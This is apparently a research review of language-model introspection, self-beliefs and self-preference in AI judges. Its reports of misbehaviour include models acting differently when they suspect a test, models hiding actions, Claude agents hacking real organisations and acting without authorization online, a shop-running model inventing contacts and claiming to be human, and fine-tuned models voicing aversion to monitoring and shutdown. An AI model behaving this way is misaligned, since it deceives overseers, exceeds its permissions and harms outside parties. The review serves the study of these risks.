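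So these models' reports don't show that they can recognize an injection as an injection. But a model can detect a state without knowing what caused it, just as someone drinking wine on a boat can tell she is dizzy without knowing whether the wine or the waves are responsible. Singh and colleagues accept this, and say their results don't prove that models can't introspect. They also accept that Lindsey's test requires access to internal states, because the text contains no sign of the injection.

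Odd text does not always lead a model to make a false report. In one of Lederman and Mahowald's experiments, the model's first reply was a single stray word, such as "Bread", instead of the usual "Ok". Without an injection, neither of their models ever claimed to detect a thought, even though the stray word was in the conversation.

### Answers that are already in the text

Singh and colleagues also challenge a test that Li Ji-An and colleagues introduced in 2025. Ji-An and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B short sentences describing actions, such as telling a crying baby that you love her. They chose a direction w in the space of the model's activations and labelled each sentence 1 or 0 according to whether the model's activations h for that sentence gave a high or low value of w · h. They then showed the model some labelled sentences and asked it to label new ones. It did better than chance,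 which they took as evidence that it could monitor its own activations.

Singh and colleagues took one of their directions from a probe trained to separate right actions from wrong ones. The model could therefore have labelled the sentences by judging the actions, without using its activations as evidence. To test this, they shuffled the moral labels before training the probe, so that the direction no longer had an obvious meaning. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have scored by always giving the more common label.

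Ji-An and colleagues also used the directions along which the activations varied most, chosen without reference to morality. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the labels for these directions from the vectors that represent each word before the network processes the sentence. The classifiers predicted the labels at least as well as the model did.

They found the same problem in a 2026 test by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues. In that test, a model read false information, such as that the capital of France is Rome, and predicted how strongly its activations favoured the true answer or the false one. Classifiers given only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", predicted this about as well as the model did, or better.

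Ji-An and colleagues also reported that models could control their activations. When they asked a model to write a sentence like the ones labelled 1, its activations moved in the matching direction. But if those sentences all describe kind actions, writing another sentence about a kind action will move the activations in that direction anyway.

*In-Context Neurofeedback* describes a stricter test. The model had to repeat one fixed sentence 50 times and received a score after each repetition. The score came from a probe on its activations, such as one that measured how positive they were in tone, but the model was told only to get the highest score it could. Some sessions gave high scores for positive activations, others gave them for negative ones, and the rest gave random scores. In one typical set of results, the activations became more positive under all three rules, so the model wasn't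 responding to the score. Across four models and three sets of sentences, some effects were significant, but they were small and inconsistent.

Lindsey had more success with an easier task. He asked models to copy out a sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums. The pattern for aquariums in their activations was stronger when he told them to think about aquariums than when he told them not to. Even when he told them not to, it was slightly stronger than the patterns for words he hadn't mentioned. Lindsey told these models what to represent, whereas those in the neurofeedback test had to work it out from a score. Models therefore seem to have some control over their activations when they are told the target, but there is little evidence that they can find the target themselves.

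### How models detect an injection

Researchers can examine a model's internal computations to see whether it detects injections in some trivial way. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* does this for Gemma3-27B with an approximation of the network that breaks its computations into features, each of which responds to a particular pattern.

Two groups of features matter most. "Gate" features are active when nothing unusual is going on, and they push the model to answer "no". A much larger group, the "evidence carriers", responds to injected patterns. Different concepts activate different carriers, but they all act on a common set of gates. Detection therefore works roughly as follows:

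1. The injected pattern activates many evidence carriers in the next few layers.
2. Together, the carriers suppress the gates in later layers.
3. With the gates suppressed, the model no longer answers "no" by default and can report an injection.

To check this, the researchers reset the most important gates to their normal level during an injection, and the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. They also tested whether the model could still name the concept if they began its reply with a statement that it had detected a thought. Its success rate fell less, from 57.7% to 46.2%. This supports Lederman and Mahowald's view that noticing an injection and identifying the concept are largely separate.

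Another result is evidence against the explanation that the model just tends to say yes. If an injection worked by pushing the model towards "yes", the opposite injection should push it towards "no". The researchers took the difference between the patterns for two concepts and injected it in both directions. The model reported an injection in both directions for 23% of pairs of easily detected concepts.

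The ability to detect injected thoughts seems to come from post-training. Before post-training, Gemma reported an injected thought in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. Published versions of another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, allow each stage of its training to be tested separately. It couldn't tell trials with an injected thought from trials without one after fine-tuning on example responses, but it could after preference tuning.

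Post-training also seems to suppress some of the ability. When the researchers removed the direction in Gemma's activations that makes it refuse requests, it detected 63.8% of injections instead of 10.8%, and its false reports rose from 0% to 7.3%. Gemma may have learned to deny having thoughts, even when it could detect something. It is unclear why a model would develop this ability, since nobody injects concepts during ordinary training. Lindsey suggests that the mechanism originally served some other purpose.

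### Locating the change

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a test that is harder to pass by saying yes. The researchers showed a model ten labelled words, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked for the label of the affected word or "none". The text was the same whether or not they injected a concept, and they scored only the first token of the answer, so the model couldn't get clues from its own reply. They also didn't need another model to grade the answers.

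The experiment used six sets of labels, including digits and letters, in order and shuffled. A model that picked a position at random would be right 10% of the time.

| Model | Right position after an injection (average) | Correct "none" without one (average) | Correct "none" (range across label sets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% | 73–97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% | 13–97% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% | 50–100% |

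All three models did much better than chance at finding the injection, but their false alarm rates depended heavily on the labels. With shuffled digits, Llama's answers indicated an injection in 87% of the trials without one. The success rates are close to a best case because the researchers chose the layer, strength and 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials.

A general tendency to say yes can't explain how the models picked the right position out of ten. Nor did they simply react to any disturbance, since they found the right position less than 10% of the time when the researchers injected random patterns of the same size. They also did badly when the researchers replaced one of the ten words with the concept word itself and injected nothing. This partly answers Singh and colleagues, but one unexpected word in a list is much less strange than an instruction to be obsessed with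 something.

Zou and colleagues found two groups of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one position in the text to another. "Gate heads" affect whether the model reports a change, and "router heads" in a later layer affect which position it names. The researchers combined the gate heads' output from an injection at one position with the router heads' output from an injection at another. The models named the router heads' position in about 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position in 3% to 5%. When the researchers reset the gate heads to normal, the models answered "none" much more often, even when the router heads still carried the position.

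*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found no single attention head that mattered much for detection. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Zou and colleagues' result, because their task requires the model to carry information from one of ten positions to its answer. Both studies found that a separate step determines whether the model reports a change. Neither establishes whether the model could explain a change that arose naturally during its reasoning.

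### What would count as introspection?

Part of the disagreement is about what introspection means, and the example of a model estimating its own temperature makes this clearer. At each step, a model gives every possible next token i a score zᵢ, and the software then picks a token with probability

P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where T is the temperature. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 0. The first has a 98% chance at a temperature of 0.5, but only a 73% chance at a temperature of 2. The software applies the temperature after the network has calculated the scores, so the network sees only the tokens that result.

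Comsa and Shanahan's definition counts a model's accurate estimate of its own sampling temperature as introspection. Song and colleagues' definition doesn't, because anyone who reads the model's text can make the same estimate. *In-Context Neurofeedback* recounts that Song and colleagues asked a model to write either a "crazy" or a factual sentence and then estimate its temperature. The model generally gave a high estimate for the crazy sentence and a low one for the factual sentence, whatever the real setting.

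The two sides would therefore look for different evidence. A researcher could test for introspection in Comsa and Shanahan's sense by changing a model's internal state and checking that its report changes to match. Song and colleagues would also require the model to report that state more reliably than an onlooker who uses no more computation. Concept injection seems to meet this stricter standard for detecting a change, at least if the onlooker can see only the text. It is much weaker evidence that models have privileged access to what the change was.

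Singh and colleagues think that even privileged access isn't enough for introspection in their strong sense. They imagine a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever its activations exceed a certain size. It would detect many injections, and no onlooker who saw only the text could match it, but it wouldn't be monitoring its own states in any interesting sense. Strong introspection requires a representation that is about another of the model's representations, such as "I was guessing when I gave that answer". They would want experiments in which models with and without such representations should behave differently, and evidence from inside the network of a separate monitoring process.

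Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly is a form of introspection if the anomaly is internal, the report depends on it, and the report doesn't simply put the state into words. They argue that the gate heads help meet this last condition, because a model can carry information about an injection's position without reporting it.

Singh and colleagues ask for a separate process of the kind the gates provide, and they call *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* a first step in this direction. But the program they imagine also has a separate step that determines whether it prints its message. The experiments are therefore good evidence that models can detect some of their internal states, but not that models have thoughts about those states.

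### Checking an explanation from the inside

Detecting an injected concept is very different from explaining a decision, which the model that described carrying the 1 did incorrectly. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked inside a model for signs of whether its explanation of its choices depends on what produced them.

In Plunkett's earlier experiments, models learned to make choices using random weights and could then report the weights. A follow-up study trained Qwen3-32B to choose products for 100 fictional characters, each of whom gave a different weight to features such as price and noise. The model trained only on choices, and it learned to make them long before it could describe how it made them. After 1,000 training steps, its choices fitted the characters' weights well (a correlation of 0.82), but the weights it reported hardly matched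 its choices (0.25). After 3,000 steps, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

Atkinson and colleagues then trained both versions of the model further on new characters, one at a time. This gave them 32 pairs of models that made similar choices, but only one model in each pair described its choices accurately. For every model, they measured how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. In the accurate models, both tasks relied most on layer 38. In the inaccurate ones, reporting also relied most on layer 38, but choosing relied most on layer 49. On a scale where 1 means the two tasks used the new weights in exactly the same way, the average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones.

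This suggests that an accurate report draws on the same stored information as the choice it describes, while an inaccurate report draws on something else. If the measure works more widely, developers could use it to check explanations that are otherwise too long or complicated to verify. But all 32 accurate models came from one version of Qwen and all 32 inaccurate ones from another, so the measure may partly reflect other differences between the two versions. The models were also describing the preferences of fictional characters, so researchers would need to test whether the same signs appear when a model explains its own decision.

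## Does an AI's belief about what and where it is change how it acts?

In some experiments it does. Language models make different choices after training on text about how AI systems behave, and one model wrote code differently when it thought it was taking a test. Showing that the belief caused the change is harder, because training that changes how a model describes itself can also change its behaviour directly.

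Some of these beliefs are about the agent's nature, such as "I am an AI system" or "I am no good at this". Others are about its situation, such as "this is a test". Suppose an actor playing a doctor sees a colleague collapse on stage. What he should do depends on his nature, since he isn't a doctor and can't treat her himself, and on his situation, since the collapse may be in the script.

To show that an AI's belief about what and where it is affects how it acts, researchers would need to change the belief, check that it changed, and then measure behaviour they hadn't trained directly. Few studies do all three.

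### Reading about AI

A model learns from its training text how AI systems behave, and later learns that it is one. Some of that text describes machines that deceive people or seize power. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested in *Alignment Pretraining* whether such text makes a model misaligned, meaning it tends to act against its developers' intentions.

The researchers compared four models with 6.9 billion weights each, which is small by current standards. All four were trained on roughly 550 billion tokens, but with different text about AI. The first model's training text was unfiltered. For the second, a filter removed about 9% of the pretraining data, including most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on the unfiltered text plus millions of artificial documents, such as news articles and film plots, in which an AI faced a high-stakes choice. The AI did the harmful thing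 in one model's documents and the right thing in the other's. These documents made up about 1% of the text.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between two actions in 4,174 situations. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to either the developers' goals or the model's own. The artificial documents covered situations like 2,671 of these. The researchers left the other 1,503 out of the documents to test whether the effect would carry over.

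| Text about AI in training | Harmful choices, situations the documents covered | Harmful choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about harmful AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Reading about well-behaved AI has a large effect, which extends to situations the documents didn't cover. The evidence that reading about harmful AI does damage is weaker. Extra text of this kind raised the rate by 6 points in the first set of situations and not at all in the second. Also, picking at random between the two options would score 50%, and the model with ordinary text scored close to that, so it may have had no clear idea of what an AI would do.

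All four models then went through the same post-training. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI made harmful choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The gap shrank from 36 points to 25. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra text about harmful AI now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that was trained on more examples of it.

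The experiment changed what the models read and then measured their choices, but it doesn't establish what they believed. A model might have learned that AI assistants behave well and then acted as an AI assistant would. Or it might have learned that deceiving people is a bad idea for anyone, since the documents also explained why the AI rejected the harmful option. To find out, researchers could tell the same model that it is a human manager and give it the same choices. If it chose equally well, what it had learned wasn't specific to AI.

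Choosing an action from a list is also easier than carrying it out. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models were too weak for long tasks with tools, so the scores measure only which actions the models tend to choose, not how they would act as agents.

### Claiming to have feelings

Training can also change what a model says about its own nature. *When AI Says It Feels* (Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba, 2026) describes a study in which James Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models to claim to be conscious. The models then said that they disliked having their reasoning monitored, were sad about being shut down, and wanted lasting memory and more autonomy, although the training text had stated none of these preferences. The effect was larger in GPT-4.1 than in two open models, Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1.

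These are stated preferences, which may not affect how the models act. The same models remained cooperative and helpful on practical tasks. To test whether a model's professed sadness about shutdown affects its behavior, researchers could let it avoid shutdown by doing its task less well, and compare it with a model that hadn't had the training.

It is also unclear whether the new preferences follow from a belief. In fiction, robots that say they are conscious often go on to say that they fear being switched off. A model that has learned to say it is conscious may express the same fear simply because it is continuing this familiar pattern.

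Ishikawa and colleagues looked for effects beyond a model's statements about itself. They trained five small models by reinforcement learning on 90 questions such as "Do you fear death?", rewarding answers that expressed feelings and a sense of self. They trained a second copy of each model with the reward reversed. When asked whether it was anxious about its existence ending, one copy of Qwen3-4B answered yes and called awareness of mortality "a fundamental part of being human". The other replied that as an AI it had no feelings.

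Despite these opposite self-descriptions, the two copies did about equally well on standard tests. In 81% of the comparisons, the copy that claimed feelings either did better or lost less than 2% of its score. All five copies that claimed feelings scored 0.5 to 1.9 percentage points lower on a test of common misconceptions, but they answered correctly more often, by 0.2 to 1.6 points, when users suggested answers of their own.

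Comparing two trained copies is sensible because almost any extra training makes a model somewhat worse at other things. But most of these tests measure skills such as reasoning and following instructions. They suggest that a model can claim to have feelings without losing much ability, but they don't show whether it would act on the feelings it claims.

A model might also say one thing about itself and internally treat another as true. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience* (2026) checked for this by asking several open models many questions about their own sentience and then applying "truth-classifiers", which other researchers had developed to detect whether a model is lying. The models denied being sentient, and the classifiers gave no reliable sign that the denials were lies.

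The paper treats this as evidence that the models aren't sentient, but it is better evidence that their denials are sincere. A denial could be sincere and still mistaken if the model learned from its training text that AI systems aren't sentient and applied this to itself without examining anything. The check also concerns only belief, and a model that sincerely thinks it has no feelings might act the same if it thought it had some.

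### Learning to feel incapable

The strongest evidence that a self-belief can affect unrelated behaviour comes from an experiment based on the theory behind cognitive behavioural therapy. According to the psychiatrist Aaron Beck, a core belief such as "I am incapable" shapes what a person notices, how she explains and reacts to events, and whether she tries. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, tested whether the same happens in language models.

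Researchers trained ten open models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. They used about 340 reactions for each of six beliefs: that one is worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the opposite of each. Each copy of a model learned from the reactions for only one belief, and those reactions almost never named it. The prompt described the model as an ordinary person talking with a counsellor.

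The researchers then tested whether the belief had taken hold, using a questionnaire written by clinicians that describes 96 situations and offers six replies to each, one for each belief. On kinds of question that differed from the training material, the models chose the reply matching the relevant belief 17% of the time before training, which is the rate expected by chance, and between 31% and 41% of the time afterwards. A general shift towards gloomy or cheerful answers explained only part of the change.

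Finally, Wu and colleagues measured behaviour on other tasks. When "I don't know" was an option on factual questions, models trained to feel incapable chose it 7 to 16 percentage points more often than models trained to feel capable. The two groups did about equally well without that option, so the "incapable" models hadn't lost any knowledge. On questions that both groups could answer, the "incapable" models answered "I don't know" about three to six times as often.

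The researchers predicted this effect before testing, and it held in all five sets of models. Their prediction that models trained to feel worthless would be less likely to state a need of their own also held in all five. Training a model to feel unlovable had no clear effect on its behaviour, and several other measures depended only on whether the belief was positive or negative. The beliefs didn't make models more willing to comply with harmful requests.

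These models may not have learned anything specifically about themselves. Wu and colleagues also had them answer the questionnaire about two other people, Sam and Jordan. The models' judgements of Sam and Jordan changed about as much as their judgements of themselves, to within 2.4 points, even though Jordan never appeared in the training. The belief seems closer to "people are incapable" than to "I am incapable". It still affected what the models did, so a belief can change how an agent acts without being specifically about that agent.

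### Adopting a character or learning a habit?

These results have two competing explanations. Training may change the model's idea of who it is, which then changes its behaviour. Or training may change the behaviour directly, and the model's self-description then changes to match, just as a man starts calling himself a smoker after he takes up smoking.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, defend a version of the first explanation. They argue that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, "the Assistant", which is the character that users talk to. Each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is.

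This would explain why training on insecure code can cause emergent misalignment. Some invented numbers show how the inference could work. Suppose the model starts with a 5% probability that the Assistant is malicious. A malicious programmer slips a security flaw into a piece of code half the time, and an honest one does so by accident 1% of the time. After a single flawed example, the probability that the Assistant is malicious is

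(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 72%.

If the user had asked for flawed code, perhaps for a lesson on security, and either kind of programmer would supply it 90% of the time, the example would be no evidence about the Assistant's character, and the probability would stay at 5%. Consistent with this, researchers have found that models trained on the same insecure code don't become broadly harmful if the training prompts request such code. This technique is called inoculation prompting.

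The second explanation can also account for this. A model might learn the habit of writing insecure code when someone asks for it, and we would not expect a habit tied to that request to spread.

Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin answers in German. The training included no examples of an assistant answering in German, but the model answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin. The description came before the behaviour, so a description can cause behaviour, at least when the behaviour is simple and the description states it outright.

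Wu and colleagues' results also count against the second explanation. Their training contained no factual questions, so it can't have directly taught the models to answer them with "I don't know". When they put the belief in the prompt without changing the weights, it had the predicted effects on behaviour in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model. But a model that reads a description of an incapable person might play that part, which would also lead it to say "I don't know" more often.

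Other evidence suggests that a model's description of itself can differ from how it behaves. When Vaugrante and colleagues retrained harmful models on good examples, the models' ratings of themselves improved faster than their behaviour did. If the self-description controlled the behaviour, the two should have improved at the same rate.

Marks and colleagues' account can accommodate this, because it attributes behaviour to the character, and a character can describe itself falsely. They warn that a model trained to deny having emotions might infer that the Assistant has them and is hiding them. For the same reason, they would prefer that a model with confidential instructions say it can't reveal them rather than claim it has none, since the false claim would suggest that the Assistant is willing to lie. On this view, developers who change only what a model says about itself may get a different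 character from the one they wanted.

Wang and colleagues found an internal feature in GPT-4o that strongly affected emergent misalignment. The model behaved worse when they strengthened the feature and better when they weakened it. The feature was also active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. This suggests that the training drew on the model's existing idea of a bad character, as Marks and colleagues would expect.

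Marks and colleagues don't claim that the account is complete. It is also hard to refute, because human-like behaviour counts in its favour, while they usually attribute odd behaviour to the model's limited ability to portray the character. For example, when Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, it worked out that it does, answered that it doesn't, and then corrected itself. They compare this to an actor with contradictory stage directions.

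A more decisive experiment would train two copies of a model to behave the same way but describe themselves differently, then put both in a situation that neither had seen in training. If they behaved differently there, the self-description must have affected how they acted; otherwise, it probably had no effect.

### The shopkeeper in a blazer

Because so much of their training text is by and about people, models sometimes describe themselves as human. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". OpenAI's o3 has claimed that it ran code on its own MacBook Pro.

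In the best-known case, a model kept up the claim for hours. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by text message, while employees of Andon Labs, an AI safety company, did the physical work.

On 31 March, the model invented a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs. When an employee there pointed out that Sarah didn't exist, the model threatened to find another supplier. It then said it had signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security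 staff.

The episode ended after the model noticed that it was April Fool's Day and made up another story. Its notes described a fictitious meeting with the security staff at which it learned that someone had modified it to believe it was human, as a joke. It gave employees this explanation and went back to running the shop.

The model's instructions accurately described it as "a digital agent" and said that humans would handle the physical tasks. But they also described it as the owner of a business, with a name, an email address and a home office, and most such owners in its training text were probably people. Marks and colleagues think the model was drawing on human characters when it portrayed the Assistant. If so, its self-model came from those characters and was wrong about what it could do.

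The false belief seems to have affected the model's conduct, since it promised deliveries it couldn't make. But the invented conversation came first, and the claim to be human may have been a continuation of that story rather than the cause of what followed. Anthropic doesn't know what set off the episode, and notes that parts of the setup were misleading. For example, the model believed it was using email when it was using the messaging service Slack.

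### Working out which one is you

An agent can know what kind of thing it is and still not know where it is. In John Perry's example, a shopper knows that somebody's sack is leaking sugar before he realises that it is his own. *Evaluating Self-Orienting in Language and Reasoning Models* describes a simple test of whether an agent can locate itself. The agent has to reach a goal on a grid, but nobody tells it which figure it controls. People first work out which figure is theirs and then head for the goal.

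Someone who loses track of her cursor on a crowded screen shakes the mouse to see which object she controls. Bongard's robot also acted to learn about itself when it chose the movement that would best distinguish between its candidate models. When an agent has to work out which figure it controls, its belief clearly affects how it acts, because an agent that picks the wrong figure will plan a route for something it can't move.

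GPT-4o identified its figure efficiently and came close to the best possible performance. o4-mini, which reasons at length before answering, did not show this ability, but o3, another reasoning model, did. The paper suggests that more advanced training, which teaches a model to revisit and correct its reasoning, restored the ability in o3. This is plausible, but the models differ in other ways, and three models are too few to isolate the cause.

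### Suspecting a test

A model's belief about whether it is being tested matters more to developers than its other beliefs about its situation. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its test results will make it look safer than it is.

Suppose a model misbehaves 2% of the time when it suspects a test and 10% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in a share a of the tests it takes, the rate that researchers measure is

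a × 2% + (1 − a) × 10%.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. In the imaginary model, that change alone would lower the measured rate of misbehaviour from 9.8% to 8.4%, so the training would appear to have made the model slightly safer. If the model came to suspect 80% of its tests, the measured rate would be 3.6%, but the model would still misbehave 10% of the time in ordinary use.

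Researchers often measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model mentions a test in its written reasoning. This misses any suspicion that the model doesn't write down. It also doesn't show that the suspicion affects behaviour, since a model might remark that a situation looks artificial and then act as it would have anyway. To find out, researchers have to change what the model believes. Apollo Research and OpenAI did this and reported that models hid their actions less often when they believed they were in a test and more often when they didn't.

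Hua and colleagues built a model that shows the effect clearly. According to Marks and colleagues, Hua's team trained a version of Llama Nemotron on documents stating that Llama Nemotron adds type hints (notes about what kind of data each part of a program expects) to its code only during evaluations. The model then added type hints when the researchers told it that it was being evaluated, or when it could work this out for itself.

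To behave like this, the model had to believe both that the documents' description of Llama Nemotron applied to it and that it was being evaluated. It would have had no reason to add the hints at all without the first belief, or to add them at that moment without the second.

Hua and colleagues also weakened the second belief directly, by adding a pattern to the model's activations. The model then wrote code as it would in ordinary use, even when the prompt contained a sign that it was in a test. The pattern might have suppressed type hints without changing the belief, but this is unlikely because the researchers derived it from the model before it learned the habit. This is unusually direct evidence that a belief about a situation can control behaviour. But type hints are harmless, and the researchers had deliberately created the link between the belief and the behaviour. A model that had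 learned by itself to behave better in tests might be harder to change.

### Real targets in a test

Tests can also go wrong when they turn out to involve the real world. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. Anthropic found the cases by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). Anthropic's later post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), explained that an outside firm's test environment was misconfigured, which gave the models internet access. The models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking, as intended for the tests.

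We can't tell from the break-ins alone what a model believed about its targets. An agent in this position might mistake a real company's server for part of the exercise, or it might recognize the server as real and carry on. Clearer boundaries or a habit of checking might prevent the mistake. But if the agent knew the server was real, the problem would be its goals, and a more accurate belief about where it was wouldn't help.

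The same post mentions that Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorized actions on the live internet during a UK AI Security Institute test in which internet access was deliberate. A faulty test environment therefore can't explain every incident of this kind.

Even an agent that wants to avoid real harm has to decide how sure it must be that a target is simulated. Suppose that breaking into a simulated system is worth 1 point, that breaking into a real one costs 1,000, and that the agent gives a probability q to the target being simulated. Going ahead is worthwhile on average only if

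q × 1 − (1 − q) × 1,000 > 0,

which means that q must be above 99.9%. An instruction that describes the task as an exercise can't justify that much confidence, because the people who wrote it may not know that the environment is connected to the internet. The agent would need to check the target for itself, or stop and ask.

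## Do models judge their own work differently from that of others?

Language models sometimes prefer their own work to better work by other models. Most of these mistakes probably happen because the work is hard to judge, since models make nearly as many mistakes in favour of other models' poor work. Telling a model that something is its own work often has a clearer effect on its judgement, even when the claim is false.

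Developers use models as judges to compare AI systems and to supply rewards during training, so a judge that favoured its own work could distort both. Rating one's own output above equally good output from others is usually called self-preference. A judge's "own" output here means anything produced by the same model, whether or not the judge remembers producing it. Kaddour and colleagues' judging agents, for example, ran the same model as the agents whose code they judged, but had no part in writing that code.

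### Recognition and preference

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) proposed that models prefer their own text because they recognize it. They showed Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 pairs of summaries of the same news article, one by the model and one by another model or a person. They asked which summary was better and, separately, which one the model had written. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When two models each compared their own summaries with the other's, their average scores for their own added up to more than 100%, so at least one model overrated its own summaries.

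The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries. After training on 500 articles, both were more than 90% accurate. Versions of the models that were better at recognizing their own summaries also preferred them more strongly. Versions trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, fitted the same trend.

Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes preference. In a more direct test, they labelled the summaries with their sources and sometimes swapped the labels. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary carried their own label. Swapping the labels had no clear effect on the other set, or on Llama 2. Llama 2's choices depended mostly on the order of the summaries, and changed 89% of the time when the researchers reversed it.

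### When is the preference justified?

A model may prefer its own answer because that answer is better. For example, a model that compares its answers with another model's on 100 questions might have the better answer on 60.

| | Its own answer is better | The rival's answer is better |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for itself | 54 | 20 |
| Votes for the rival | 6 | 20 |

The model votes for itself 74 times, and 54 of those votes are justified. Let A be the share of questions on which its answer is better, L the rate at which it votes for itself on those questions, and I the rate at which it votes for itself on the others. Its overall bias is then

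(1 − A) × I − A × (1 − L) = 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.14.

This figure understates the problem because the six times the model failed to vote for its own better answer offset some of its 20 unjustified votes for itself. Only the metric I measures how often the model votes for its own answers without justification.

Even the 20 unjustified votes may not be favouritism. The model did badly on those 40 questions, so it may also be bad at judging answers to them. If it chose at random, it would vote for itself on about 20 of them.

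Familiarity is another possible cause. Koki Wataoka and colleagues found that judges prefer text with low perplexity, which measures how surprising a model finds a text. For N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁)).

Models tend to write text to which they assign high probability, so their own text usually has low perplexity for them. A model that scored predictable text higher when judging would favour its own answers without recognizing them, but it would also favour another writer's answer that was equally predictable.

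### Comparing a judge's mistakes

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, developed a way to separate favouritism from poor judgement. They took questions on which a judge's answer was worse than a rival's, then looked for other models whose answers were also worse than the rival's. They replaced the judge's answer with one of these and had it vote again. If s(own) is the probability that the judge votes for its own worse answer, and s(other) the probability that it votes for another model's worse answer, then

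self-preference = s(own) − s(other).

In the example, the model voted for its own worse answer on 20 of the 40 questions. Suppose it also votes for the worse answer on 18 of the 40 when another model wrote it. Then only two of the 20 votes can be attributed to the answer being its own, and poor judgement accounts for the other 18, or 90%.

The real results were similar. Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies with this baseline, using 16 models and 37,448 comparisons. They report that evaluator uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of measured self-preference on average, and that about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. The average includes reductions of more than 100%, which occurred when a model judged its own wrong answers more harshly than other models' wrong answers. Counting these as 100% would lower the average to about 85%.

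In Panickssery and colleagues' experiment with news summaries, one of the four studies, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 voted for their own worse summaries about half the time. They voted for other models' worse summaries even more often, by 18 to 23 percentage points, so the rate for their own summaries does not by itself show a strong bias toward their own work.

Some self-preference remained, especially in larger models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B voted for its own wrong answers 23 points more often than for other models'. For Qwen2.5-72B, the difference was 19 points.

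The baseline shows that judges make similar mistakes about other models' work, but it doesn't show directly that uncertainty causes them. As some further evidence that it does, Roytburg and colleagues found that when a judge's votes about its own answers to a question were close to evenly split, its votes about other models' answers usually were too (a correlation of 0.85). The baseline could also hide some real bias, because the replacement answers came from any model that had failed the same question, possibly including models closely related to the judge. If a judge favours those models, subtracting its votes for them makes its self-preference look smaller.

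### Grading against a checklist

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, left relatives out of the comparison. They also gave judges a simpler task, which was to decide whether an answer met one specific criterion, such as containing no commas or passing a particular software test. A program could check the right verdict. For each judge, they calculated

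ratio = (share of its own failures that it passed) / (share of unrelated models' failures that it passed).

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On software tests, the ratio was about 20 for GPT-5, 6 for GPT-oss-120B, and between 0.8 and 2.2 for the other ten judges. On simple instructions, such as avoiding commas, almost all the ratios were above 1, but only two significantly. Judges showed much more self-preference when they compared two answers directly than when they used a checklist.

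GPT-5's ratio is so high partly because it was a very good judge, with 97% of its verdicts on the software tests correct. A judge that passes 10% of its own failures and 0.5% of other models' failures has a ratio of 20, although it rarely makes either mistake. A model could also approve its own failures without favouring itself. If it misreads a task, it may write the wrong code and then approve it because of the same misreading. Pombal and colleagues say that the bias remains after controlling for task difficulty and judge quality, but these controls don't rule out a misunderstanding particular to one model.

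Their results also link self-preference to how well judges could recognise their own outputs. This is compatible with Roytburg and colleagues' finding that most apparent self-preference is ordinary error. Both studies found that some bias remained and that it was large for some of the most capable models.

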